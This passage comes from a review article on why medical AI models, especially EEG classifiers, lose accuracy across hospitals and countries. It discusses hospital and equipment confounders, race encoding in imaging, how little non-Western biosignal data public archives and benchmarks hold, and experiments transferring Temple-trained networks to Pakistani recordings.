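The combined figure was high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate AUROC, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A program that scored images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai higher, would rank all those pairs correctly, and Zech and colleagues calculated that its AUROC would be 0.861.

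A network the team trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% versus 33%), so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia even within a single hospital.

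To test whether prevalence was responsible, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUROC rose to 0.899 for the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 for Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the rise at the training hospitals is far too large to be due to chance.

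Some of the apparent loss of accuracy in a new population may therefore come from an inflated score in the old one. The original combined model did better in Indiana than models trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, although these differences could be due to chance.

The same thing could easily happen with EEGs. Suppose engineers pool the Temple recordings, about half of them abnormal, with recordings from a Pakistani community survey in which nearly everyone is healthy. The model could learn to treat the 50 Hz hum from Pakistan's mains power as a sign of a normal EEG and then label sick patients in Rawalpindi as normal, so adding Pakistani data would have made it worse for Pakistanis. EEG models can recognise which dataset a recording came from, as a later section describes.

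### Race as a possible shortcut

If a model can detect a patient's race, it could use that as a shortcut too. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from images alone, which radiologists had generally assumed to be impossible. The networks' AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

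The team could not find what allowed the networks to predict a patient's race from X-rays. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses in the records reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. The networks usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with all of it. They also predicted race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, so differences in equipment are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

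*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasounds, but predicted race poorly and did even worse at another institution. To predict race, the models seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

A model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Recent work suggests that reliance on race explains little of the performance gap between groups, at least in chest X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to find a disease encoded about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. If disease training had taught the models to rely on race, they should have encoded more. Black patients' higher rate of missed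 diagnoses also tended to disappear once researchers adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro, 2026) compared three ways of adapting one frozen encoder. The most accurate method also encoded race most strongly, but its performance gaps between groups were not consistently larger or smaller. The encoder's early layers held the least information about race and produced the largest gaps. Removing information about race therefore seems an unreliable way to make a model fairer.

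A shared decision threshold may matter more, as Yang and colleagues' X-ray results suggested. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) supports that explanation with 117 chest X-ray models built on nine pretrained encoders. All this work is on images, so it provides little evidence on whether EEG or ECG models use race as a shortcut.

### Physiological differences between groups

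Some differences between groups are physical and would remain if every hospital used the same machine. Skin pigment affects any sensor that uses light, because melanin absorbs some of the light. On dark skin, less light reaches the detector of a PPG sensor, so the pulse signal is noisier. Pulse oximeters are also less accurate on dark skin, by amounts given in a later section, although in theory pigment shouldn't affect them, because they use the part of the signal that changes with each heartbeat and the pigment's absorption doesn't change.

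Pigment doesn't affect an EEG in this way, but other features of the head do. *Harmonized-Multinational qEEG Norms (HarMNqEEG)* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists skull thickness, hair thickness and the skin's electrical resistance among the things that change the signal's overall size.

Age has the best-documented effect on EEG rhythms, and it looks similar in very different countries. *EEG Data Quality in Large-Scale Field Studies in India and Tanzania* (2025) reports an average alpha frequency of 9.5 Hz in Indians aged 15 to 24 and 9.6 Hz in Tanzanians of the same age. Among people aged 65 to 74, the average was 8.6 Hz in India and 9.0 Hz in Tanzania, but that difference could be due to chance because the average for older Indians is uncertain.

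The average for the adults in Haryana was over 1 Hz higher than for the young Indians in that study, who differed much less from the Tanzanians. The Haryana adults were 27 on average, so age hardly explains the gap. Regions of India may really differ, but a different headset or method of finding the peak seems a more likely cause. Comparing the Haryana adults with the Tanzanians would have shown a "national" difference about ten times as large as the one between the young people in the two-country study.

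Schooling seems to matter less than age for EEG measures. *Brain health in diverse settings* (Hernandez, Baez and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,298 healthy adults from five Latin American countries, Ireland, Italy, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Age and scores on a short cognitive test were the main predictors of EEG measures, ahead of education and sex. People with less schooling had weaker signs of organised networks between brain regions, but schooling and cognitive scores are related, so it is hard to separate their effects.

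Income could affect the EEG partly through nutrition. Li and colleagues compared 44 Barbadian schoolchildren who had been malnourished only in their first year with 62 healthy classmates of similar age. An EEG classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The sample was small, and the team had no outside group to test the classifier on. Still, malnutrition in infancy appears to affect the EEG years later, and researchers comparing a rich country with a poor one could mistake that effect for an ethnic difference.

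Studies that directly compare countries disagree on whether resting EEG differs between populations. *Resting State Healthy EEG* (2020), which describes a Cuban database, cites earlier studies from several countries that found a strong effect of age and no cultural differences. *Comparison of brain activity metrics in Chinese and Russian students* (2024) found no significant difference when students closed their eyes after looking at a blank screen. A difference appeared after they had watched a video of their own face (P = .044), which suggests different reactions to the video more than different resting rhythms. *Different Resting State EEG Features in Children from Switzerland and Saudi Arabia* (Alahmadi, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2016) compared 95 Swiss and 102 Saudi children and did find differences.

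### Country and amplifier in the HarMNqEEG project

To learn whether EEGs differ between ethnic groups, researchers would need to record people of the same age from several groups on the same amplifier. HarMNqEEG comes closer to this than most studies. Li and colleagues gathered EEGs of 1,564 healthy people aged 5 to 97 from 14 studies in Barbados, China, Colombia, Cuba, Germany, Malaysia, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Every site used the same software to calculate the signal's strength at each frequency. The central team then converted the results to a common reference and removed differences in overall amplitude.

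The recordings still clustered by study. The team compared each study's average at each of 18 electrodes with the common norm for people's age, and 77% of these averages differed significantly. After the team corrected for each study, none did, which is unsurprising because it tested the correction on the same data used to calculate it.

Li and colleagues also compared statistical models of signal strength, scoring their fit from 1 (worst) to 0 (best) with a penalty for complexity. A model that used only frequency scored 0.995, and adding age improved the score to 0.164. Letting the average also vary by country, device or study improved it to 0.117, 0.119 and 0.111 respectively. Age evidently matters far more than country or device, which improved the fit by almost the same amount.

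Country and device are tied because they are nearly the same grouping. Ten of the twelve devices appeared in only one country, and the other two don't help much in separating the effects of country and equipment. Chinese and German volunteers shared one type of amplifier, but the Chinese were 15 to 26 years old and the Germans 22 to 77, so their ages barely overlap. Volunteers in Barbados and New York shared the other, but only 62 Barbadian children can be compared with New Yorkers of the same age. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects with their data.

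The same problem came up when they needed a correction for the Barbadian children but had too few healthy children to calculate one. They used Cuba's correction because the two countries are similar socially, ethnically and in climate. But the Barbadian recordings came from the same kind of machine as New York's, so if the machine is what matters, New York's correction would have been the better choice.

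So it is unknown whether EEG differs between ethnic groups after controlling for age and amplifier. HarMNqEEG recorded each person's age, sex and country but not their ethnicity, and it had no site in South Asia or on the African mainland. Its corrections could also hide a real difference. Removing overall amplitude removes the effect of skull thickness along with that of the amplifier, and correcting for each study removes any differences particular to its participants. Ethnicity seems unlikely to affect resting rhythms as much as age does, since country added so little to the fit, but a smaller effect might still matter to a model that relies on subtle features.

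### Why a fall in accuracy does not reveal its cause

Countries differ in many of these ways at once. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, and hospitals in the same health system often buy the same machines. Where neurologists are scarce, family doctors may refer only the most severe cases, and the few specialists who label the recordings may have trained together.

Even a careful external validation can leave it unclear why a model's performance dropped. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), a model from Duke University did worse at two other sites. Emory University's patients were younger than Duke's, and more of them were Black. The other collection, from iCAD, had older patients and no information on race. Cancers made up 46% of cases in Duke's test set, 26% at Emory and over 99% at iCAD. Emory's result can't be attributed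 to race, because age and the share of cancers also differed.

Different causes can also produce the same performance score. Imagine 1,000 EEGs, of which neurologists in Philadelphia would label 200 abnormal. The model flags 180 of those 200, so its sensitivity is 90%. Suppose neurologists in Rawalpindi are more cautious and would also label 50 borderline EEGs abnormal, of which the model flags 15. Its sensitivity is now 195 out of 250, or 78%, although the patients, the EEG machine and the model are the same.

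Suppose instead that the neurologists in both cities agree, but poor electrode contact in Rawalpindi hides 24 of the abnormalities that the model would have flagged. The model then finds 156 of 200, which is also 78%. Better electrodes would solve this second problem but not the first. To tell the two problems apart, the hospital could ask Philadelphia neurologists to relabel some of its recordings, or it could record the same patients with both sets of equipment. A later section compares such designs.

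## Whose recordings make up the public biosignal datasets?

To tell whether new patients or new equipment caused a model's errors, researchers need recordings from many populations, made on many machines. Most can't afford to collect these themselves, so they rely on public archives. One of the largest is PhysioNet, an American website that has shared biosignals since 1999. *Demographic reporting in biosignal datasets* (Jiang, Ashar and colleagues, 2024) examined the 175 datasets of human recordings that PhysioNet held in July 2023.

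North America supplied 91 of the 175 datasets (52%), all but two of them from the United States. Europe supplied 32%, Asia 6%, and South America and Oceania 2% each. None came from Africa. The remaining 6% had no location or included people from several countries. These figures count datasets, so a dataset of ten patients counts as much as one of ten thousand. Some small datasets are extracts from larger ones. The figures show where the research happened and are only a rough guide to who was recorded.

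Few of the datasets reported participants' race or ethnicity. Only 23 of the 175 (13%) reported race, 14 reported ethnicity, and 12 (6.9%) reported all four of age, sex, race and ethnicity. Another 25 reported none of them. Even among the American datasets, fewer than one in five reported race. The only ethnic categories used were "Hispanic or Latino", not Hispanic or Latino, and "unknown", which can't distinguish a Punjabi from a Norwegian. Jiang and colleagues also found that if a large archive leaves out race, so do the datasets extracted from it. For most PhysioNet datasets, then, nobody can check whether a model works equally well across racial and ethnic groups, even if many members of each group are in the data.

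Heart recordings are the largest group on PhysioNet, with 54 datasets, and a later section covers ECGs. Only nine datasets consist mainly of brain and nerve recordings. For such recordings, researchers often use NEMAR, an American archive of EEGs and related signals. In August 2024, 42.8% of its studies came from the US, 8.2% from the UK and 5.8% from France. China was the only non-Western country with more than ten studies. About two-thirds of the datasets came from healthy people. Only about half of the EEG datasets specified the model of the recording device, and the rest are of little use for telling whether differences come from the patients or the equipment.

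Research on children's EEGs follows the same pattern. Morales, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of developmental EEG*, reviewed 700 articles published in six journals between 2011 and 2023. Only 48% stated the country, so the team inferred the rest from ethics approvals and authors' addresses. By this count, 45% of the studies took place in North America, 40% in Western Europe, 3% in Latin America, 2% (about 14 studies) in South Asia and less than 1% in Africa.

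Among the 182 studies in the review that gave numbers, the median share of White participants was 78% and the median Asian share was 4%. If all the participants are pooled, the shares are 55% and 24%, but most of the Asian participants belonged to one very large study. Both sets of figures probably overstate the field's diversity, because teams with nearly all-White samples may be less likely to report race at all. Missing ethnicity data is also a problem in AI research on patients. *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research* found that the studies it reviewed rarely reported ethnicity.

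Including the children missing from these datasets could change the conclusions. Morales and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh that found the opposite relation between family circumstances and EEG strength to the one usually found in rich Western countries. A model trained on Western children to detect the effects of poverty might therefore get the direction of that relation wrong for children in Dhaka.

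### What EEG foundation models learn from

EEG foundation models need far more data than one study can supply, so their developers pool public archives. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 55 such models, about half with a first author at a Chinese institution. The recordings have a different geographic distribution. According to Lahiri and colleagues, they come overwhelmingly from Temple, PhysioNet and MOABB, a collection of datasets for brain-computer interfaces, which let people control devices with their brain signals.

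The models LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE appear in many comparisons. PRISM, a model Lahiri and colleagues built in India, has two versions that differ only in their pretraining data.

| Model | Built in | Hours of recordings | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM (2024) | Shanghai | 2,500 | Temple and MOABB |
| CBraMod (2025) | Hangzhou | 27,062 | Temple only |
| REVE (2025) | France | 61,415 | 92 datasets, Temple among them |
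| PRISM, narrow version (2026) | India | Not stated | Temple and a PhysioNet set of 109 volunteers |
| PRISM, diverse version (2026) | India | 4,170 more than the narrow version | The same, plus South Asian hospitals |

All five rows of the table include recordings from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. REVE has the widest range of sources, but if it used the whole Temple archive that CBraMod was trained on, about 44% of REVE's hours came from that hospital. The number of datasets is therefore a poor measure of diversity, because 91 small experiments on students can contribute less data than one large hospital.

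The Temple recordings that dominate the public data come from a hospital serving a part of Philadelphia where many residents are Black or Hispanic, so the archive may well be more diverse than most European ones. But the recordings all come from one health system, with a limited range of equipment and one group of neurologists who share the same habits. A model could learn patterns that reflect these shared conditions rather than the brain.

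The South Asian recordings in the diverse version of PRISM came from 9,663 people, at about 26 minutes each, a typical length for a routine EEG. The hospitals used machines from Natus, Nihon Kohden and BPL, with different references. If the Temple portion was as large as CBraMod's, South Asia supplied about an eighth of the total hours. That is less than the region's share of the world's population, but far more than any other model in the table could have had. A later section examines whether the South Asian data helped.

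The next large source will probably be American too. The Harvard Electroencephalography Database, which appeared in 2025, comes from four hospitals in Boston. Using it would make the models less dependent on data from Philadelphia, but both cities are in the north-eastern United States.

### What the benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed collection of datasets and scoring rules for comparing models. It could reveal that a model works only on familiar patients, provided that it includes unfamiliar ones. Three of the 14 datasets in EEG-Bench, the clinical benchmark from Kastrati and colleagues, are from Temple, and they supply 5,344 of its 6,701 recordings (80%). LaBraM's best score on the benchmark, a balanced accuracy of 0.838, was on Temple's normal and abnormal EEGs. Since LaBraM was also trained on Temple recordings, that result is closer to an internal test than to evidence about a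 new population. Training on a hospital's recordings doesn't guarantee a good score there, however, as LaBraM scored only 0.565 on Temple's epilepsy recordings.

Newer benchmarks are larger. Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) assembled 42 datasets with about 260,000 hours of EEG in *NeuroAtlas*. They object that most earlier benchmarks, including EEG-FM-Bench (14 datasets) and AdaBrain-Bench (13), represent each clinical area with a single dataset. A benchmark with one seizure dataset can't show how well a seizure detector works at a different hospital, let alone in a different country. *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 tasks and 94 datasets, but most tasks still use one main dataset. *Toward OpenEEG-Bench* (Guetschel, Aristimunha and colleagues) gathers the ten datasets that developers of recent foundation models used most often.

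These benchmarks mostly list their datasets by name rather than by country, so the table below assigns each one to the country of the hospital or laboratory that recorded it. A dataset counts as clinical if the benchmark uses it to detect disease, abnormal events or sleep stages, or to find interference in hospital EEGs. The table leaves out experiments on brain-computer interfaces, emotion and mental effort.

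| Benchmark | United States | Rest of the West | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG-Bench (14 clinical datasets) | Three from Temple; CHB-MIT (seizures, Boston); nine small studies of Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and head injury | Sleep-Telemetry (Netherlands) | None |
| NeuroAtlas (25) | Two from Temple; CHB-MIT; eight sleep studies | Helsinki (Finland); Siena (Italy); SeizeIT1 (Belgium); SeizeIT2 and Epilepsiae (several European countries); Bonn (Germany); DCSM (Denmark); DOD (France, with some US patients); HMC and Sleep-EDF (Netherlands); ISRUC (Portugal); MASS (Canada); UCDDB (Ireland) | NMT (Pakistan) |
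| NeuralBench (11) | Three from Temple; CHB-MIT; Parkinson's disease; schizophrenia; sleep arousals; children's mental health | Sleep-EDF (Netherlands); dementia (Greece) | Depression (Malaysia) |
| OpenEEG-Bench (4) | Two from Temple | ISRUC (Portugal) | Depression (Malaysia) |

Many datasets appear more than once in the benchmarks. Counting each once leaves 41, of which 25 are American and 14 come from elsewhere in the West. The other two are NMT, which comes from the military hospital in Rawalpindi, and a Malaysian study of 64 people with or without depression. By this count, the benchmarks contain one South Asian clinical dataset and none from East Asia, Africa or Latin America.

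A different inclusion rule would change the count slightly. The table leaves out NeuroAtlas's Chinese patients with recent strokes because they were imagining hand movements for a brain-computer interface. Counting by country also misses diversity within countries. One of the American sleep studies, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, recruited Black, Hispanic, Chinese and white Americans, so researchers can use it to compare ethnic groups within one health system, which they can't do with the Pakistani collection.

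East Asia is much better represented in non-clinical datasets. Of the six in OpenEEG-Bench, two are Chinese and one is Korean. The Chinese datasets contain recordings of volunteers watching emotional film clips, and the Korean one contains recordings of imagined speech. A developer could therefore truthfully report good results on "Asian" EEGs after testing a model only on healthy Chinese or Korean volunteers. Those results would be weak evidence of how well the model works for epilepsy patients in South Korea, and even weaker evidence for those in India.

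Kontras and colleagues say a benchmark needs several datasets per clinical area, partly because populations differ. Of the four benchmarks, theirs best meets this need, with seven continuously labelled seizure datasets and 15 sleep datasets, but all 22 are Western. It uses NMT only in a separate test of classifying whole recordings as normal or abnormal. A model could therefore top the seizure and sleep rankings without ever having processed an EEG from outside Europe and North America.

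### Open clinical EEG datasets from outside the West

Some more non-Western datasets exist that the benchmarks don't use. The main ones with patients and diagnostic labels are these:

| Dataset | Country | Size | Labels | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMT | Pakistan | 2,417 recordings | Normal or abnormal | Contec KT88-2400, ear reference |
| NMT-5k | Pakistan | About 5,000 recordings, to judge by its name | Normal or abnormal | Contec KT88-2400, ear reference |
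| CAUEEG | South Korea | About 1,400 recordings | Normal, mild cognitive impairment or dementia | Hospital system, 19 scalp channels |
| Hauz Khas | India (Delhi) | 10 patients | Before, during or between seizures | AS40 system |
| Depression study | Malaysia | 64 people | Depressed or healthy | 19 scalp channels |
| Epilepsy field study | Guinea-Bissau and Nigeria | A few hundred people | Epilepsy or healthy | Emotiv consumer headset, 14 channels |
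| BrainLat | Several Latin American countries | 780 people, only some with an EEG | Dementias, Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis or healthy | 128-channel research system |

Until recently, there was little public data for seizure detection. *Epileptic Seizures Detection Using Deep Learning Techniques* (Shoeibi, Khodatars and colleagues, 2021) describes eight public datasets, and the Delhi set is the only one from outside the West. Another of the eight contains recordings from five dogs and two people. The most popular was the Bonn collection, with 500 single-channel segments of less than 24 seconds each.

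Besides their limited size, the two Pakistani EEG collections, NMT and NMT-5k, use the same model of amplifier, the same reference and the same labelling procedure. If a model trained on Temple data does badly on both, the second result adds little information about the cause, because neither collection varies the equipment while keeping the population the same. Most of what researchers know about how EEG models perform on South Asian patients therefore comes from recordings made with one make of amplifier.

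The datasets also have little in common. The Korean patients have memory problems, the Malaysian patients have depression, and the West African patients have epilepsy. The West African patients wore a 14-channel consumer headset, while the Latin American participants wore up to 128 electrodes. As in the HarMNqEEG project, the equipment varies with the country, and here the disease does too.

Lahiri and colleagues promised to publish EEGs from 200 Indian patients, half with epilepsy and half with conditions that resemble it, such as fainting or seizures with a psychological cause. All the recordings come from Natus machines, an American make that many Western hospitals also use. Comparing them with Natus recordings of Western patients would remove the difference in equipment, which is one of the differences that complicate every test on NMT.

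### Why there are so few

Neurologists are a bottleneck because they have to label the recordings. If NMT's two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every recording, labeling all 2,417 would have taken about 800 hours of specialists' time, which is very scarce in Pakistan.

Some EEGs can't be labelled from the trace alone. For the 200 Indian patients, specialists also relied on video monitoring, response to treatment and long-term follow-up, and they excluded anyone whose diagnosis was still uncertain. This care was warranted because up to a quarter of people whose epilepsy resists treatment turn out to have been misdiagnosed. The correct label for a half-hour EEG may therefore not be known for months or years.

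But a shortage of neurologists to label recordings can't fully explain the lack of public non-Western data, because foundation models pretrain on unlabelled recordings. The 9,663 South Asians in PRISM's training data show that the region's hospitals already have these in large numbers. Labels are the harder problem for benchmarks, but for pretraining the difficulty is getting recordings out of the hospital.

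Sharing old clinical EEGs costs a hospital money, though less than recording new patients. Liu and colleagues describe EEG collection as expensive because researchers must recruit participants, design the experiment and control the surroundings. A hospital with existing recordings has already paid for that, but it still has to convert files from different manufacturers, remove names, check the quality and pay for storage. The benefits go mostly to developers elsewhere, so a busy public hospital has little reason to prioritize sharing.

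Privacy rules are a further obstacle, because a hospital must establish whether it may release health data and whether the data may leave the country. Temple handles this with a user agreement, after which researchers can download the files automatically. Guetschel and colleagues would like benchmarks to stop using datasets with such restrictions, because outsiders can't freely verify the results. Their argument is sound on reproducibility, but excluding restricted datasets would remove both Temple sets from OpenEEG-Bench. It might also make benchmarks less representative by shutting out hospitals in countries where releasing patients' data without an agreement is illegal or politically impossible.

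Rules also affect which details a dataset can include. Morales and colleagues note that some countries discourage or forbid collecting data on race and ethnicity because of past persecution and genocide. In their review, 51% of American studies reported race, compared with about 13% of studies from other countries. If a journal required all studies to use American racial categories, the resulting data from Pakistan would be of doubtful value, since language or province might be more informative there.

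Habit may matter as much as any of these. All five foundation models that Guetschel and colleagues compared had been tested by their developers on the same two Temple sets. A new model has to be tested on those sets to be compared with the old ones, and the next benchmark then includes them because everyone uses them. Guetschel and colleagues chose their ten datasets for this reason. Banville and colleagues preferred datasets that need no manual steps to obtain. Both choices are sensible for benchmark builders, but they favour datasets that are already popular and convenient. A Nigerian dataset that nobody has used has neither advantage, even if it is free to download.

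### Do EEG caps exclude people with some types of hair?

An EEG electrode has to touch the scalp or connect to it through conductive gel. Thick, tightly coiled or braided hair can interfere with this contact, and researchers often cite this as a reason that few Black people are included in EEG studies. According to Morales and colleagues, a team may not recruit people whose hair looks difficult, or may record them and later discard the data as too noisy.

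There is some evidence that equipment designed for straight hair works less well on other hair types. In South Africa, a research team and a manufacturer lengthened the electrode pedestals in a widely used infant EEG cap, which improved scalp contact and signal quality in babies with curly or tightly coiled hair. Other researchers suggest recording how much gel each person needs and adjusting for it statistically. This adjustment reduced or removed differences in data quality between hair types.

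Almost no one had tested the assumption that Black participants generally give worse signals until Lewendon, Özdemir and colleagues compared Black and White participants directly in *Mind the Cap*. At a university in the United Arab Emirates, they recorded 30 Black and 30 White people with dry electrodes, which need no gel. They also analysed another team's recordings of 27 Black and 26 White people, made with gel or saline ("wet") electrodes. Their five measures included the number of bad electrodes, the share of data lost to interference and the size of the measurement error.

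They did not find worse data from Black participants on any of the five measures with either system. Women's data were worse than men's on some measures with both systems, so the measures were sensitive enough to detect at least some differences. Longer hair might explain this gap, though they compared participants by sex, not by hair length.

The experimenters' notes from the dry system suggest that the cap was harder to fit on Black participants, but the signal was no worse once they had it. This is more consistent with the South African result than it first appears, because both suggest that good contact is achievable but difficult with standard equipment and limited time. A university laboratory can spend an extra twenty minutes fitting a cap, but a technician with many patients waiting may not be able to, and a baby won't sit still that long.

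With about 30 people in each group, the study would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time, so a moderate disadvantage could have gone unnoticed. It also has no recordings from people who stayed away because the gel would ruin an expensive hairstyle, or whom a researcher turned down in advance. Still, the results weaken the excuse that teams must wait for new technology before recruiting Black participants.

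Hair also can't explain most of the gaps in the archives. Standard caps suit the straight or wavy hair that most people in India and Pakistan have, yet South Asia supplied only one of the 41 clinical datasets in the benchmarks. In West Africa, where hair might have been a serious obstacle, researchers recorded patients with a cheap consumer headset.

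## Do EEG models trained on Western patients work on Asian patients?

EEG models trained on patients in Philadelphia lose accuracy on patients in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, but they can still do better than guessing. In an early test, Khan and colleagues, who released the NMT recordings from Rawalpindi, trained two neural networks on the Temple recordings from Philadelphia. Both networks did about as well as guessing when they classified Pakistani EEGs as normal or abnormal. Another team later repeated the experiment with the same network designs and test recordings, and its networks beat guessing by a little over half as much as locally trained networks do. The poor results in the early test therefore probably had more to do with data processing than with differences between the patients' brains.

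### Temple-trained networks in Rawalpindi

Khan and colleagues set aside 185 of their 2,417 recordings for testing, 95 of them normal and 90 abnormal. They used two published network designs. The "shallow" network mostly measures signal strength in different frequency bands, while the "deep" one has more layers and fewer built-in assumptions.

| Network | Trained and tested at Temple | Trained at Temple, tested in Rawalpindi | Trained and tested in Rawalpindi |
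|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 85%, AUROC 0.93 | 45%, AUROC 0.48 | 72%, AUROC 0.72 |
| Deep | 84%, AUROC 0.92 | 48%, AUROC 0.46 | 77%, AUROC 0.84 |

A program that called every test recording normal would have been right 51% of the time. A badly placed threshold can't explain the low accuracies, because the AUROCs were near 0.5 too. With 185 recordings, a network that guessed would usually have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58, so the values just below 0.5 don't mean that the networks ranked the recordings backwards. The team reports a similar drop for networks trained on Rawalpindi data and tested on Temple data, but gives no figures. *Corrigendum* (Khan, Ul Ain and colleagues, 2022), published two months later, changed only the authors' affiliations.

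Differences between South Asian and American EEGs may not fully explain the result, because the Rawalpindi patients were much younger, with a mean age of about 25 compared with 49 at Temple. The two sites also used different amplifiers and original references, and only 15% of the Rawalpindi training recordings were abnormal, compared with about half at Temple.

None of these differences easily explains an AUROC near 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how common abnormal recordings are, and the test set was almost evenly split between normal and abnormal recordings. The original reference should no longer affect the data, because the team subtracted the average of all channels from each channel to match Temple. Each channel records v − r, where v is the voltage at its electrode and r is the voltage at the original reference. Since r is the same in every channel, subtracting the average removes it.

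Age could substantially lower the AUROC, because healthy children have slower EEG rhythms than adults. But age alone seems unlikely to bring it down to 0.5, because the false alarms in children would have to cancel out everything the network got right in adults.

A mismatch in data format fits the pattern better. Suppose the software passed one hospital's voltages to the network in microvolts and the other's in volts, a millionfold difference in the numbers. A network trained and tested at the same hospital would work normally, but one trained at either hospital would fail at the other. Nothing in the paper points to a specific error of this kind, and Khan and colleagues describe scaling the recordings as the networks' designers did. But after fine-tuning on Rawalpindi recordings, the deep Temple network beat the network trained only there, so it had apparently already learned something useful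 about Pakistani EEGs.

### The same test with different processing

Darvishi-Bayazi, Ghaemi and colleagues (2023), in *Amplifying Pathological Detection in EEG Signaling Pathways through Cross-Dataset Transfer Learning*, repeated the experiment with the shallow and deep designs and two others. They trained each network at least five times from different random starting points and tested on the same 185 Rawalpindi recordings. They processed both hospitals' data the same way, dropping the first minute of each recording, reducing the rest to 100 readings a second and cutting off extreme voltages. Then they subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which cancels any constant difference in scale, whether from the software, the amplifier or the thickness of the skull.

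The table gives the balanced accuracy of three of the networks. The third, TCN, is a larger design that can use longer stretches of signal.

| Network | Temple to Temple | Temple to Rawalpindi | Rawalpindi to Rawalpindi | Rawalpindi to Temple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Deep | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| TCN | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The shallow and deep networks scored 45% and 48% in the earlier study, and 62% and 63% in this one. (Accuracy and balanced accuracy are nearly the same on a test set this evenly split.) The patients, their ages, the amplifier and the labels were the same in both studies, so they can't explain the improvement. Rescaling may not account for all of it, because the later team also used different training settings and randomly distorted some of the training data to make the networks more robust. Either way, the 2022 result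 is poor evidence that American models are useless for Pakistani patients.

Averaged over all the networks trained on Temple recordings, balanced accuracy still fell from 0.818 at Temple to 0.623 in Rawalpindi. Locally trained networks reached only 0.713 on the Rawalpindi recordings, so the 0.09 gap between the two groups is a fairer estimate of what the Temple networks lacked than the full drop of 0.195. The gap might have been wider with equal amounts of data, because the local networks had only 325 abnormal recordings to learn from, while the Temple networks had more than a thousand.

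The scarcity of abnormal recordings in Rawalpindi may also explain why transfer in the other direction, from Rawalpindi to Temple, was worse. Networks trained in Rawalpindi scored 0.58 to 0.66 at Temple, 16 to 24 percentage points below networks trained at Temple.

Age may well explain part of the remaining gap, and scoring children and adults separately would be a simple way to check. Differences in what counts as "abnormal" may also contribute. *Quantity versus Diversity* (Poziomska, Dovgialo et al., 2024) compared the Temple collection with 55,787 recordings from 39 hospitals, all with reports in Polish. Epilepsy accounted for 87% of the abnormal recordings at Temple but only about 26% of those in the Polish collection. A network trained on the Temple data has therefore learned mostly to separate epilepsy from normal EEGs, and could miss other kinds of abnormality in Warsaw as easily as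 in Rawalpindi. Models in the study also lost considerable accuracy when illnesses, recording procedures and labeling standards varied, which a difference between Western and Asian brains would not explain.

### Changing the reference and nothing else

In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) tested how much processing matters when the patients stay the same by making three versions of every Rawalpindi recording. One version used the average of all channels as the reference, one used the electrode at the top of the head, and one used the linked ears. The brain activity, the amplifier and the neurologists' labels were the same in all three.

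A network trained only on the average-reference version had a balanced accuracy of 0.666 on that version and 0.555 on the others. This drop of 0.11 is slightly larger than the 0.09 gap between Temple-trained networks and local ones, so a routine processing choice can evidently reduce accuracy as much as moving a model from Philadelphia to Pakistan. The choice of reference probably didn't cause the Temple gap, since the Rawalpindi files were already in average-reference form.

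Foundation models were less sensitive to a change of reference. The team froze LaBraM, CBraMod and BIOT, which was pretrained on six American datasets, and trained a simple classifier on each model's features using one reference at a time. Accuracy on the other references was only 0.010 to 0.014 lower. However, balanced accuracies were only 0.62 to 0.65 before the change, which left less room for a drop.

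The team then tested whether a classifier could tell from each model's features which of the three references a recording used. It was right 80% of the time with CBraMod's features, 74% with LaBraM's and 53% with BIOT's. Yet CBraMod's diagnoses worsened least when the reference changed, which shows that features can carry information about the equipment without the diagnosis depending on it.

Mussabayeva and colleagues tested what happens when a diagnosis does depend on the reference by weighting the training data to create a shortcut: 60% of abnormal recordings used one particular reference, up from the one-third expected by chance. A classifier trained this way did well on test recordings with the same pattern. When they reversed the pattern without changing the recordings, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.60 in one typical run, while a control classifier trained without the shortcut stayed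 at 0.77.

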